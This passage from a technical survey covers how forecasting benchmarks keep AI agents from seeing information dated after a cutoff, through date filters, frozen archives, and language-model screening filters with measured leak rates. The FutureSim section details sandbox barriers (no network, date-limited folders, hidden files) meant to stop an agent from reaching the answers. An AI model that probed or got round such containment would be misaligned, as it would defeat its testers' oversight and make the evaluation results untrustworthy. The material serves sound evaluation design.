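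Alur and colleagues then tested whether the leaks had improved their results. Removing every flagged response changed the Brier score (lower is better) only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with five or more flags raised it to 0.1166. The judge missed some leaks, which limits what these checks can show, but a small live test supports the same conclusion. On 64 questions whose outcomes nobody yet knew, the system scored 0.100 against 0.111 for market prices, so its skill did not depend on leaks. With so few questions, its lead over the market could be chance.

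When they used gpt-oss-120b as the forecasting model instead, it reached a Brier score of 0.1076 on a set of prediction-market questions, better than every other model they tried, but they rejected the score as "a mirage". They found leaks in 17.09% of its search queries, which affected 57% of the questions. If the 17.09% counts everything the judge flagged, it is probably too high, since four out of five flags in the hand check were wrong. It also can't be compared directly with the 1.65%, because it counts queries, each of which can return several results. Still, the comparison suggests that leakage depends on what a model searches for as well as on the search service, so a low rate measured with one model may not hold for another.

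The available evidence does not give a leak rate for two other search services, Exa and Tavily. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used Exa with a date limit to find headlines for 10,000 training questions. They warned that wrong article dates could let later information through, but did not measure how often this happened. In *OracleProto*, Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) passed date-limited results from Tavily through a screening filter, which kept only 40% to 43% of them. Not all of the removed results were leaks, because the filter also removed schedules and speculation about dates after the cutoff, which a forecaster at the time could have read.

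Any of these rates can also change when a company alters its search engine. On 1 August 2026, Android Authority's *It's not just you* (2026) reported that the time filters in Google's search menu had stopped working worldwide and were returning results from random dates. The "before:" operator that El Lahib and colleagues used still worked. Google fixed the fault within days (Android Authority, *Google Search patches bug that broke time filters*, 2026), but a tester who relied on the menu that week could have collected unrestricted results without noticing. El Lahib and colleagues have published their questions, queries and page addresses, so others could rerun the audit to check whether the rates have changed.

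## Frozen archives and what they guarantee

A date filter relies on a search engine's estimate of a page's age. A frozen archive relies on something easier to establish, the day on which a program saved a copy. If a crawler saved a news page on 20 June 2026, every word in the copy existed on 20 June, including the sidebar, the adverts and any corrections to the article. The copy is safe for a cutoff date of 1 July whatever it is about, and nobody has to read it to find out. Writing c for the capture date:

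if c < t0, the copy contains no text from after t0

An archive of pages captured before a chosen date contains no later information, as long as the recorded capture dates are right, nobody has altered the copies since, and the model receives those copies instead of fresh downloads. Under these conditions, the archive can err only by leaving out information that was already available. For example, an article published on 30 June but crawled on 2 July is missing from a 1 July archive, although a forecaster could have read it by then.

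The guarantee covers only the words in each saved copy. People or software still decide which pages to save or discard, which to list first in a search and which questions to ask, and knowledge of later events can influence all of these decisions. Four projects from 2025 and 2026 pair forecasting questions with a frozen archive but differ in how much of this influence they control: Bench to the Future, FutureSim, Hindcast and FABench.

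### Where the copies come from

FutureSearch collects web pages for each forecasting question while the outcome is still unknown. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method with hundreds of questions and tens of thousands of saved pages for each. Once the events were over, an agent (a model that searches and reads in several steps) could forecast them from the saved pages. FutureSearch calls this form of backtest "pastcasting".

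The agent reaches the pages through RetroSearch, a search tool FutureSearch first built for another purpose. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare models on 89 web research tasks, so that models tested in different months would search the same version of the web.

The second edition, BTF-2, is much larger. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, started from 1,499 questions that FutureSearch had asked in October 2025 and resolved in December. They removed 82 that were ambiguous, had mismatched dates or had answers someone could have known beforehand. The remaining 1,417 have about 10,100 saved pages each, and the archive holds about 8.7 million different pages.

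Published counts for the third edition, BTF-3, differ. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) gives 1,907 questions, of which 1,515 are yes-or-no and 392 ask for a number. The research organisation Epoch AI repeats those figures in *BTF-3*, its page about the test. FutureSearch's evaluations page, which carries tournament results from November 2026, gives the current count of 2,386 questions, of which 2,015 are yes-or-no and 371 are numeric. The number of numeric questions fell by 21 while the total grew, so FutureSearch has presumably removed or reclassified some questions as well as added new ones.

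The other three projects take their documents from existing collections. FutureSim uses CC-News, a continuous crawl of news sites by the non-profit Common Crawl. Goel and colleagues prepared 7.36 million articles from 141 news sources, dated January 2023 to March 2026. About 7.12 million are available when the simulation starts, on 24 December 2025, and the other 244,000 are added day by day over the next 88 days. The agent decides when to move to the next day and can revise its forecasts as the news comes in.

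*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses Reddit instead of news because people there discuss events early and in detail. Its 18.3 million documents come from 20 Reddit forums and cover January 2024 to January 2026. Nearly all are comments, and 220,943 are posts. The questions are 216 markets from the prediction site Polymarket.

FABench has the largest archive of the four. To cover recent developments, Wang and colleagues took about 20.1 million English-language captures from CC-News, all from before 1 July 2026. For background, they added 684 Wikipedia articles on the people, organisations and topics in the questions, using the last revision of each before that date.

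| Archive | Documents | Period of the forecasts | Date that controls access | How search ranks documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTF-2 | 8.7 million web pages | October–December 2025 | A cutoff for each question | Live Google search |
| FutureSim | 7.36 million news articles | December 2025–March 2026 | The article's date, of unclear type | Word matching and an embedding model from mid-2025 |
| Hindcast | 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments | Mostly from 31 January 2026 | Time of posting | An embedding model from 2025 |
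| FABench | 20.1 million news captures and 684 Wikipedia revisions | From 1 July 2026 | Capture or revision date | Word matching |

### Enforcing the date outside the model

All four projects put the date check in software that the model cannot change. FutureSearch, for example, stores the cutoff on its server, which returns nothing later than the simulated present, whatever the agent requests. A model given the whole archive and told to ignore everything after t0 would have to read the later documents to know which ones to ignore.

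Hindcast's archive is a database in which each row is one post or comment, marked with the exact time its author posted it. Every request carries the condition created_at < t0, and the database applies it to each row before returning anything. The agent has one tool for searching and four for opening a post, a comment, a discussion thread or an author's history, and the condition applies to all five. If the thread tool had no such check and t0 were 15 October 2025, the agent could find a post from September, open the discussion below it and read replies from November.

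Ye and colleagues add a second check to the search tool. They divide the archive by month, with a separate index for each, and the program searches only the indexes up to the month of the cutoff. They say that a leak through search would require both checks to fail on the same document, but this holds only for documents from after the cutoff month. If the cutoff is 15 October, a post from 20 October is in an index the program searches, so only the row-by-row check keeps it out. The monthly division also saves time, since searching three months takes about 0.14 seconds and searching all 25 takes 0.84.

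Ye and colleagues write that because the database enforces the cutoff, "the agent never needs to be trusted with it". An agent can narrow a search by forum, author or start date, but it cannot move the cutoff. Even a badly written query or a deliberate attempt to find the outcome returns only posts from before the cutoff. The claim applies only to retrieval, not to the model's memory.

FutureSim needs stronger protection because its agents can run commands on a computer and open files directly. A date limit on the search tool would be useless if the agent could read next month's articles from the disk. Goel and colleagues therefore run each agent in a sandbox, an isolated process with its own restricted view of the computer, and set up three barriers:

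- **No live web.** The sandbox blocks every network connection except the one to the company that runs the model. It also blocks the web search tools built into the agent software, and commands such as curl, which downloads web pages.
- **Articles limited by date.** The articles sit in folders labelled by year, month and day, and the sandbox shows only the folders up to the simulated date. The search tool replaces any later end date in a query with the current one.
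- **Hidden files.** The agent cannot see the program that runs the simulation, the full dataset or the folders from other runs. It can read the list of questions and its own forecasts but cannot edit that file directly.

Each barrier blocks access that the others would allow. The date limit on articles would not stop an agent from downloading today's news, and blocking the web would not stop it from opening the dataset, which has to contain the outcomes so that the program can score forecasts. The design still depends on correct settings, because one folder left visible by mistake could expose every answer, whereas a wrong date on a Hindcast question would affect only that question.

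### Publication date and capture date

Even a perfectly enforced cutoff can let later text through if the archive dates pages by publication instead of capture, because a page can change after it is published. Suppose a news site publishes an article about an election on 10 January and adds the result on 12 January, and a crawler saves the page on 13 January. If the archive uses the publication date, an agent can read the result on 10 January, two days early. Using the capture date prevents this, because the copy is not released until 13 January, when the result is public.

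FABench avoids this by selecting news pages by capture date, but FutureSim may not. Goel and colleagues say in one place that CC-News records the date of each snapshot, and in another that their prepared collection keeps each article's publication date, but they don't make clear which date decides when an article becomes available. Common Crawl visits news sites continuously, so the two dates are probably close for most articles. But editors often update stories on the day of an event, so even with a short gap between the dates, the saved copy could include an update that reveals the answer. The prepared collection also has duplicates removed, so if the crawler saved an article twice, it matters whether the earlier or the later copy was kept.

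Hindcast uses the time of posting, which is a kind of publication date. Ye and colleagues say that Pushshift, the project that collected the Reddit data, captured posts as they appeared, which would make the posting and capture dates the same. But they filtered out documents with a voting score below 5, posts with fewer than three comments, and documents whose author or text had been deleted. A post captured the moment it appeared would have no comments and hardly any votes, so someone must have recorded at least part of the data some time after posting. This is an inference, and it does not show that the text itself was recorded later. If it was, the archive could contain a post that its author had edited since posting, still marked with the original time.

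Pushshift's delay in saving posts would make little difference for most of Hindcast's questions. Ye and colleagues set t0 to the day before each market closed, but no later than 31 January 2026, when the archive ends. Most of the markets closed after that date, so most cutoffs fall on the archive's last day. Half of the markets closed at least about three weeks after it. An edit could have revealed the outcome of those markets only if Pushshift had saved the post weeks after it appeared. The risk is greater for markets that closed before the archive ends, because an author could have edited a post the next day to say who won.

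The cutoff date, t0, is hard to determine in Bench to the Future. FutureSearch says it crawled the pages before each question resolved, so they can't include a report of the official outcome, but they may include news from the days after the question was asked. FutureSearch's BTF-2 dataset therefore lists a simulated present date and the start and end of a search window for each question.

One question, for example, asked whether Nigeria's union of university lecturers would begin a nationwide strike of at least seven days between 15 October and 31 December 2025. In the forecasting log that Liptay and colleagues published, an agent cites branch votes on 20 October and a meeting of the union's leaders on 21 October. On 22 October the union suspended a strike it had already begun, and no new one followed. The agent's use of this news is not a leak if the simulated date was 21 October or later.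 But comparing its forecast with a human forecast from 15 October would give the agent six extra days of news.

### Searching old documents with new software

An agent cannot read millions of documents, so it depends on search software to choose a few. RetroSearch is meant to resemble an ordinary Google search as closely as possible. FutureSearch describes the process as follows:

1. RetroSearch sends the agent's query to live Google search, through a commercial service called Serper.
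2. It looks up each result in its database of saved pages.
3. It removes the results for which it has no saved page.
4. A simple language model writes a new extract for each remaining result, based on the saved text.
5. RetroSearch returns the list in the same format that Google uses.

The fourth step deals with a leak in date-filtered search, where an extract can list the medallists before the agent opens the page. FutureSearch mentions no similar step for page titles, so an updated headline might still get through. The model that writes the extracts could also add information from its training, though this seems unlikely if it only has to summarise the page.

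The first step is the weak point, because present-day Google may favour pages that later events made important. Wang and colleagues also point out that the same query can return different results from one run to the next. This partly defeats the purpose of freezing the pages. RetroSearch may also return fewer results over time, because it removes pages that have no saved copy, and more of Google's top results will be pages from after the crawl. A model tested a year later could then see fewer relevant pages than earlier models did, even though the archive had not changed.

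BTF-2 offers some indirect evidence on whether the live ranking gives away answers. Liptay and colleagues had four models forecast the questions both from research summaries and with their own research through RetroSearch. Another agent had gathered the summaries from the live web while the questions were open, so they could not contain the outcomes. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better with its own research, improving its Brier score from 0.153 to 0.131. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, the score changed by 0.005 or less, and two of the three did slightly worse. If the ranking had been exposing many outcomes, all four models should have improved. The comparison cannot rule out a small effect, because the summaries may have been good enough to offset the advantage from a leak.

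FutureSim and Hindcast avoid live search, but they rank documents with embedding models, which bring in later associations if their training ended after the chosen date. The embedding model in FutureSim dates from mid-2025, before the test period.

Hindcast uses a smaller embedding model from the same Qwen3 family, which is also safe for a cutoff of 31 January 2026. But Ye and colleagues present the archive as suitable for any past t0, and for a cutoff in 2024 the embedding model would be more than half a year too new. In one experiment, they moved t0 back to as early as a quarter of the way through each market's life. For long-running markets, some of those cutoffs may fall before the model's training ended.

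FABench's word-matching formula, BM25, needs no trained model, but the extra weight it gives to rare words depends on which documents it counts. A simple version of that weight is:

weight = ln(N / n)

where N is the number of documents in the archive and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose that a politician's name appears in 50 of 20.1 million documents from before t0. Its weight is ln(402,000), or about 12.9. If the politician then became president, and the count included later articles, the name might appear in 50,000 documents, which would lower its weight to about 6.0. A search for the name together with other words would then list the old documents in a different order, although none of them had changed. Wang and colleagues prevent this by counting words only in documents from before t0. Their ranking also gives the same results for the same query every time.

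FutureSim combines its embedding model with word matching, and may have a small version of this problem. Its search tool blocks later articles from the results, which suggests the index already contains them. If the software counts words across the whole index, it uses articles the agent is not yet allowed to see. Those articles make up only about 3% of the collection, so the effect on most words would be slight, but it could be larger for a name that first became prominent in early 2026.

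Word matching can miss relevant articles that use different terms. A search for "interest rate cut" can miss an article that mentions only "monetary easing", which an embedding model would probably find. An agent can compensate by trying several wordings.

### Documents and questions chosen with hindsight

Reddit votes can also leak information about an outcome, even when the text was written before it. Suppose two people post opposite predictions the day before a market closes, and each post has a score of 3. After the result, readers upvote the correct one to 8. Hindcast's filter requires a score of at least 5, so it keeps the correct prediction and drops the other. The archive is then a better guide to the outcome than Reddit was before the result. The filter on deleted posts could have a similar effect if people tend to delete predictions that turned out wrong.

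Ye and colleagues do not report such an effect, and it is probably small in their test. Most votes probably arrive soon after a post appears, and most of the markets were still weeks from their outcome when the archive ended. A tester who used the same archive for a market that closed in mid-2025 would have less protection. Filtering only on features fixed at posting, such as length, or using vote counts recorded before t0 would fix the problem.

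The choice of markets is a more serious weakness. Ye and colleagues wanted to leave out markets that Reddit had barely discussed, since an archive with nothing relevant in it cannot help anyone. They began with 3,427 markets that had resolved to yes or no. For each market, a language model ran five searches for each side and scored the documents it found, giving +2 for explicit evidence for that side, +1 for vague evidence, 0 for an irrelevant document and −1 for evidence against that side. The model then compared the two totals and rated how strongly the archive supported the side that had won. Ye and colleagues kept only markets rated "strong" and chose 216 of them to balance the topics and the numbers of yes and no outcomes.

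This procedure uses the outcome to decide which questions to ask. Suppose Reddit's discussion favours the eventual winner in 70% of well-covered markets. A forecaster who always backs the favoured side would be right 70% of the time. If a tester discards the markets where the discussion favoured the loser, the same forecaster would be right every time without forecasting any better. The real test was harder than this, since even the best model picked the wrong side in more than a quarter of the markets. Still, the selection probably makes reading the archive look more useful than it would be on markets chosen at random.

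A fairer version of the test would measure how much Reddit users had written about a market, regardless of which side they supported. A count of relevant posts from before t0 would be enough, and a tester could calculate it without knowing the outcome.

Bench to the Future is better protected here, because FutureSearch wrote the questions and saved the pages before anyone knew the answers. It removed some questions afterwards, but for reasons such as ambiguous wording. FutureSim's questions come from Al Jazeera articles that report the outcomes. Goel and colleagues started with more than 10,000 articles and kept 330 questions. The questions they dropped included ones that models still could not answer in April 2026 with full access to the web. They did this to remove questions whose recorded answers were wrong, but it may also have removed questions about events that few sources covered.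 FABench's news archive was not built around its questions, but its Wikipedia articles were selected by topic after the questions existed.

### What a frozen archive costs

An agent searching a frozen archive can find only what the archive contains. News archives contain few of the company announcements, regulators' notices and trade publications that decide many questions, so Wang and colleagues supplement theirs with screened pages from the live web. Hindcast covers English-language discussion in 20 forums, whose users say little about regional politics or small companies. FutureSim has no social media posts. Goel and colleagues compared one model's forecasts for the next prime minister of Nepal with Polymarket prices and found that the model tended to react a little later than the traders. They attribute the delay to the archive, which is less up to date than what the traders could read.

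Gaps like these make a wrong forecast hard to interpret. Liptay and colleagues picked 200 difficult questions from BTF-2 and had the same agent forecast each one eight times. On 89 questions, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. The researchers could not tell whether the archive lacked the important page, the agent had failed to use it, or the outcome was unlikely.

Search logs sometimes show whether an agent missed information because the archive lacked it or because the agent didn't search for it. One question asked whether Brazil's lower house would pass a recycling and waste-reduction bill by the end of 2025. An agent gave it a 30% chance, and the bill passed shortly before Brazil hosted the UN climate summit COP30. None of the agent's 17 searches mentioned the summit. In a second run the agent found information about COP30, so the archive did contain it, but the forecast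 rose only to 35%.

Collecting pages question by question also requires planning, because FutureSearch has to write the questions, crawl millions of pages and then wait for the outcomes. A researcher who decides in December that a test from July would have been useful can't make one this way. A general news crawl is more flexible, because Common Crawl saves pages whether or not anyone has a question in mind. Wang and colleagues can run their question-writing program for any past date the crawl covers. An earlier run, set at 1 March 2026, produced 232 new questions and took another 300 from Polymarket. The method doesn't work for years before such a crawl existed.

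Once an archive exists, repeating a test takes hours instead of months. FutureSearch puts the cost at about $1 per question with a leading model, or roughly $2,000 for one pass through the 1,907 questions that BTF-3 then contained. A pass with the newest models at their highest settings cost more than $6,000.

A frozen archive stays usable, but its questions stop being a useful test once models have been trained on later data. Most leading models have now been trained past the 2025 questions in the first edition of Bench to the Future. The questions in BTF-2 lasted only a few months longer. They were asked in October 2025, and Claude Opus 4.7, which has a training cutoff of January 2026, seemed to Liptay and colleagues to be using knowledge from after that date. FutureSim's questions all resolved by 28 March 2026, so they can't be used to test GPT-6 Astra, whose stated training cutoff is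 in April.

BTF-3 is already close to the same limit. Its questions are set in late April and May 2026, and Claude Opus 5 has a training cutoff in May. Before publishing that model's score, FutureSearch asked it about five events from May, including the Kentucky Derby and the Eurovision Song Contest, and it got none of them right. Its lead over other models was also no larger on questions that resolved soon after its cutoff, where outcomes learned in training would have helped most. FutureSearch found no sign that the model had learned the answers, but it accepts that a model with more recent training has better information about that spring's news, which may help it search the archive more effectively. The models on the leaderboard have training cutoffs ranging from June 2025 to May 2026, so they start with different information even though they all search the same pages.

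New questions can replace expired ones only after there has been time for the relevant events to happen. For a model trained on text up to the end of September 2026, the earliest safe cutoff date is 1 October. With FABench's median horizon of 62 days, half of the questions set on that date would still be open at the start of December.

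## Screening live web pages with a language model: designs and error rates

A tester can let the agent search today's web and have a second model, the screening filter, remove whatever postdates t0. The agent can then reach pages that no crawler saved before t0. Unlike an archive, however, this method doesn't guarantee that the agent sees only material from before t0, because the filter can misjudge a page.

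Most of these systems still apply a search engine's date limit first, because it easily discards pages that are obviously too new. El Lahib and colleagues found later information on about a third of the pages that pass such a limit, so the language model filter still has many pages to screen out. But it can only remove material, so even a perfect filter would lose articles that a forecaster could have read at t0 but that their publishers have since updated.

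### A filter that knows the answer

The filter in Agentic Time Machine, Chai and colleagues' system, looks for two signs of a leak: a date later than the cutoff, t0, and text that states or strongly implies the answer. The filter needs the question's true outcome to recognise the answer, so they supply it along with the question and the cutoff date.

The forecasting agent has one tool for searching and one for opening pages, and a separate filter checks the output of each:

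1. The agent sends a query, and Google returns up to ten results, each with a title, an address, a short extract and sometimes a publication date.
2. Kimi-K2.5, a fast and cheap model, drops any result with a clear date outside the allowed period, whether the date is in the address, the title or the extract. It also drops results that resolve the question, even undated ones, and results whose wording treats an open outcome as settled ("won", "confirmed").
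3. The agent receives the remaining results, with no sign that any are missing.
4. If the agent opens a page, GPT-5.2 reads roughly the first 12,000 characters and labels the page as leaked, out of time or safe.
5. The agent receives the safe pages. For the others it gets a notice that access is restricted.

Both filters have instructions to keep background, previews and speculation.

In one run, the agent had to forecast the highest price of Apple shares on 23 January 2026, which turned out to be $249.41. The search filter dropped four of ten results, and the page filter blocked two of the three price tables the agent tried to open. The third table ended on 22 January, with a high of $251.00. The agent answered $250.92 by extrapolating from that table, not by looking up the actual price.

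Neither filter blocks material just because its date is missing, although the paper describes its approach as "block-when-in-doubt". As a result, in the question about Japan's Nikkei index, an undated LinkedIn extract that quoted the index on some other day got through. The agent gave that figure as its forecast, which was about 264 points too high.

### What the labelled check found

To measure the filter's errors, Chai and colleagues sampled 150 search outputs and 150 page visits from one run of 61 questions. They labelled each as one to block or keep, independently of the filter's decisions. They do not say who did the labelling, and Ma and colleagues object that the paper reports no human labels.

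| | Search outputs | Page visits |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks blocked | 24 | 41 |
| Leaks missed | 2 | 0 |
| Safe material blocked | 4 | 14 |
| Safe material kept | 120 | 95 |

The page filter caught all 41 leaks, but a sample of 41 cannot show that it never misses one. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − m)^41. That chance falls to 5% when

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/41) ≈ 7%

so the result is compatible with a filter that misses up to about one leaked page in 14. The search filter missed 2 of 26 leaks, or 7.7%, and with so few leaks the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 25%.

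Small miss rates add up over a long run. Two misses in 150 search outputs is 1.3% per search. If an agent makes 20 searches and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one leak gets through is

1 − (1 − 2/150)^20 ≈ 24%

Twenty searches is a plausible number. The team's multi-agent forecaster averaged 47 rounds of tool calls per question on a set of prediction-market questions, though that includes page visits. Misses probably cluster on certain questions, which would lower the 24%. The figure would be higher if each sampled item was a single extract instead of a whole list of results, and the paper's wording allows either reading.

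One miss involved a question about which film would be the latest number one on Box Office Mojo's weekly US chart as of 19 March 2026. The answer was *Hoppers*. A search result dated April 2019 had an extract that gave the box office for 13–15 March 2026 and listed *Hoppers* first. Chai and colleagues report that the filter also overlooked a date after the cutoff in the page's address. The filter did not recognise that the extract revealed the answer, because this required knowing that the weekly chart reflects the previous weekend.

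Their account of the case gives no cutoff date. In the Nikkei example, the cutoff was the day before the date in the question. If that was also true here, the weekend's figures were already public and a forecaster could have used them. Leaks can be hard to label even when all the facts are available.

One of the 14 wrongly blocked pages was about whether *Bugonia* would receive an Oscar nomination for Best Picture. Two days before the announcement, *Variety* published its final predictions, which included *Bugonia*. The filter blocked the article because it strongly implied that the film would be nominated, as it was. A forecaster at the time would have wanted to read it. The agent found similar predictions elsewhere, along with the film's results in earlier awards, so in this case the error only led to extra searches.

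### A reviewer that sees only the page

Wang and colleagues designed the web search in FABench to avoid such errors. Their reviewer, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, receives the cutoff date and the page's address, title, date and text, but neither the question nor the answer. It has to decide whether the text was public before t0, regardless of what the text implies about any outcome.

Before the review, a program rejects any page longer than 180,000 characters and any page from 14 prediction-market sites, where the agent could see other people's forecasts in the prices. It supplies Wikipedia articles as old revisions, which need no review, and divides each remaining page into numbered blocks.

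The reviewer first lists the blocks outside the article, such as menus and recommended articles, and the program deletes them. The reviewer may not delete part of the article to make it acceptable. If one paragraph contains later news, the whole page is excluded, because the surrounding text might still hint at what happened.

The reviewer then judges the remaining text. Its instructions are to look for later events, revised results and current values, but not to treat a future date alone as a leak, so an article from June about a product launch planned for September should pass. If the timing is unclear, the reviewer can run two web searches and read three other pages, none of which the agent sees. It returns one of three verdicts: consistent with publication before t0, leaked, or unknown. Only pages with the first verdict go through, so an undated page passes only if its content establishes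 when it was written.

The agent gets the same error message whether the reviewer withheld a page, the program blocked the site or the download failed, so it cannot tell why the page is unavailable. Each search result consists of sentences from the approved text instead of the search engine's extract. The reviewer chose these sentences without knowing the query.

In the runs that used only screened web search, the reviewer withheld 48,435 of 302,561 pages (16.0%) for disclosing later information, counting a page each time a search returned it. The share ranged from 13.1% to 20.5% depending on the forecasting model. The total loss was probably larger, since the 16.0% seems to leave out pages of unknown date. In a sample of 700 forecasts from the runs that combined the archive with web search, 66% of the places reserved for web results were filled. Blocked sites, failed downloads and duplicates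 of archived pages also account for some of the gaps.

To check the reviewer, Wang and colleagues had it judge 3,087 pages twice, once with little reasoning, as in the actual runs, and once with much more. The two verdicts matched on 95.7% of the pages. On 14 pages, or 0.5%, the low-reasoning review passed something that the high-reasoning review flagged as a leak.

This tests consistency more than accuracy. The same model did both reviews, so it may have made the same mistake twice, and nobody labelled the pages by hand. The 0.5% is therefore not comparable with a miss rate. It also does not measure how many legitimate pages the reviewer withheld.

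### Four layers of defence

The forecasting agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* combines a filter of this type with controls on other routes. Murphy describes four layers:

- **Search dates.** The search engine Brave returns only pages that it dates before the cutoff.
- **Content.** Gemini 3 Flash reads the results and drops those that contain later information. In Murphy's pseudocode it receives the results and the cutoff date, but not the answer.
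- **Data tools.** Tools that fetch share prices or economic series stop at the cutoff, though later revisions to earlier figures can still get through. A Wikipedia tool returns each page as it stood before the cutoff.
- **Blocked addresses.** The agent cannot open web addresses that appear in the question or its resolution rules, since those pages may now show the outcome.

The audit that found leaks in 15% of Murphy's search results also measured the content filter's errors. If the auditor, a different model called Grok 4.1 Fast, labeled the results correctly, the filter caught 320 of 341 leaks (94%) but also removed 577 of 1,931 clean results (30%). Nearly two-thirds of the results it removed were clean. One was a page about Dijon's usual weather, which the filter rejected because the page mentioned June 2025 in a general description of the season.

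Of the results the agent received, 21 (1.5%) were leaks, and they affected 14 (18%) of the 76 questions that used web search. This allows a rough check of the independence assumption behind the 24% figure for Agentic Time Machine. The 76 questions had about 18 retained results each, so independent leaks would have affected about 24% of the questions. Clustering therefore reduced the share only moderately.

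Ma and colleagues have better evidence for a similar rate. Their filter is given each result's title, address, date and extract but, like FABench's reviewer, not the question or the answer. They took 10,000 results that had passed the filter and used another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to look for facts from after the cutoff. It flagged 137 results (1.37%). People confirmed that all 137 contained leaks and found none in a sample of 1,000 unflagged results.

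Finding no leaks in 1,000 unflagged results means their true leak rate is probably below 0.3%, which would add at most about 30 leaks. The leak rate among retained results is therefore roughly 1.4% to 1.7%. An agent in this system can make four searches with five results each. If the filter keeps about eight of those 20, as it did in a separate comparison, and leaks occur independently, around one run in ten would include a leak.

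| System | What the filter knows | Leaks in what it let through | Safe material it blocked | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai and colleagues, search outputs | Date, question and answer | 2 of 122 (1.6%) | 4 of 124 (3%) | Not stated |
| Chai and colleagues, page visits | Date, question and answer | 0 of 95 | 14 of 109 (13%) | Not stated |
| Murphy, search results | Date only | 21 of 1,375 (1.5%) | 577 of 1,931 (30%) | A second model |
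| Ma and colleagues, search results | Date only | 137 of 10,000 (1.4%) | Not measured | A second model and people |

These rates are similar, but they come from different search services, questions and definitions of a leak. FABench is not in the table because its double review measures something else.

### Checking for leaks after the forecast

*AIA Forecaster* uses a language model to detect leaks only after the forecasts are complete, so the model's verdicts cannot change what the forecasting agent reads. The model receives the question, the outcome, the forecast and the agent's reasoning, and it can search the web to find out when something happened.

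Some of the leaks that Alur and colleagues found came from a search service that generates answers instead of listing pages. They asked it about shares in the fashion company Tapestry, with a cutoff of 21 July 2024. It returned the price on 23 July 2025, taken from a live widget, with the inference that the price had probably been lower a year earlier. They then blocked addresses that leaked often, including Wikipedia biographies of chess players, weather histories and share-price pages. A blocklist takes little effort, but it stops only pages already known to leak.

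Their estimate that 1.65% of results leaked is probably too low. The judge flagged 236 of 4,411 results. In the sample of 502 results that people checked, 16 of the judge's 81 flags were correct, which implies about 47 real leaks among the 236. The judge also missed 9 of the 25 leaks in the sample, so the team assumed it had missed the same fraction of all leaks, or about 26. The total is 73 leaks, or 1.65% of the 4,411 results.

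The difficulty is that the sample contained far more flagged results than the full set (16% against 5%), which makes the judge look better at finding leaks than it was. A sounder method is to use the leak rate among unflagged results:

- Unflagged results that leaked in the sample: 9 of 421, or 2.1%
- Unflagged results in the full set: 4,175, which implies about 89 missed leaks
- Total: (47 + 89) / 4,411 ≈ 3.1%

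This estimate assumes that the sample came from the same 4,411 results and was random within each group. It is rough because it is based on only nine missed leaks, but it suggests that removing every flagged result eliminated only about a third of the leaks. The team's finding that the score barely changed afterwards is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, although their live test does not depend on that finding.

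### Whether the filter should know the answer

Telling the filter the outcome can help it catch some leaks that are otherwise hard to recognise. One FABench question asked whether the Seattle Seahawks would beat the New England Patriots on 9 September 2026. Suppose Seattle won, and an undated page reports that Seattle beat New England. A filter given the outcome can block the page because it reports the same result. A reviewer that sees only the page has to work out when the game took place. Wang and colleagues estimate that the reviewer's training ended in early 2026, so it probably can't date the game from its training data and would have to identify the problem and look up the date.

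But Seattle had also beaten New England in the previous Super Bowl. If the undated page is about that earlier game, it is legitimate evidence, but a filter given the answer may still remove it. Wang and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both object that this makes what the agent can read depend on the outcome it is supposed to forecast.

A filter that mistakes correct predictions for spoilers can do more harm than one that loses pages at random, because it shifts the remaining predictions towards the wrong outcome. Suppose ten critics publish Oscar predictions, and seven of them include a certain film. If the film was nominated, the filter might remove four of those seven, leaving three critics who included the film and three who did not. If the film was not nominated, the filter might remove two of the three critics who left it out, leaving seven who included it and one who did not. Random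 losses would leave the balance about the same on average.

Blocking pages could also hint at the right answer. Agentic Time Machine displays a notice when it blocks a page, and an agent might notice that the articles it cannot open are mostly those predicting a nomination. The hint would be weak, because the same notice appears for pages that are too recent. No published case shows an agent using this hint, and FABench largely prevents it with a uniform error message.

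The available error rates do not settle the dispute. Filters with and without the answer let through similar shares of leaks, but nobody appears to have run both on the same pages. Chai and colleagues do not report how many of their 14 wrongly blocked pages pointed to the correct outcome, so the size of the bias is unknown. A direct test would run the same model on one set of hand-labelled pages twice, once with the answer and once without. It would count the leaks missed each time and check whether the safe pages blocked only when the model had the answer tended to favour the true outcome.

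Until someone does this, it seems safer to screen by date alone while the agent is working and save the answer for an audit afterwards. The audit can then look for spoilers without changing the agent's evidence. The judge may mistake a good prediction for a leak, as in the audit by El Lahib and colleagues, and discarding such forecasts would make the system look worse than it is.

### Whether over-blocking is the safer error

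Chai and colleagues accept more wrongly blocked pages in order to miss fewer leaks. They argue that a missed leak ends the forecast, because an agent that has read the answer has no reason to continue. A wrongly blocked page only makes the agent search longer, since the same information is usually available elsewhere on the web.

This is convincing for information that appears on many pages. Their page filter blocked 13% of safe pages. If a fact appears on three safe pages and the filter blocks each independently, the chance of losing all three is about 0.2%. If the fact appears on only one page, such as a notice from a small regulator, the chance of losing it is 13%. Facts with a single source are much of the reason for searching the live web.

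The errors may not be independent either. A filter that blocks *Variety*'s prediction because it matches the outcome could block the *Hollywood Reporter*'s for the same reason. The *Bugonia* agent did find other predictions, so the filter was inconsistent, but a more consistent filter of this type would have left the agent with fewer.

A model also needs enough searches to make up for a blocked page. FABench allows 100 tool calls per question, Murphy's agent stops after ten steps, and Ma and colleagues allow four searches while their filter discards more than half of the results. A model with few searches may never recover what a blocked page contained. When the limit is loose, over-blocking favours models that keep searching, which can change how models rank even if none of them sees a leak.

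Which error does more harm depends on what the tester concludes. If the tester concludes that a system forecasts better than people, missed leaks are the bigger concern, because they alone could produce that result. Random over-blocking would normally make that conclusion harder to establish. If the tester concludes that the system forecasts worse than people, or that searching does not help it, over-blocking is the bigger concern, because the filter may have removed evidence that people had.

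## Comparisons with the restriction on, off or replaced

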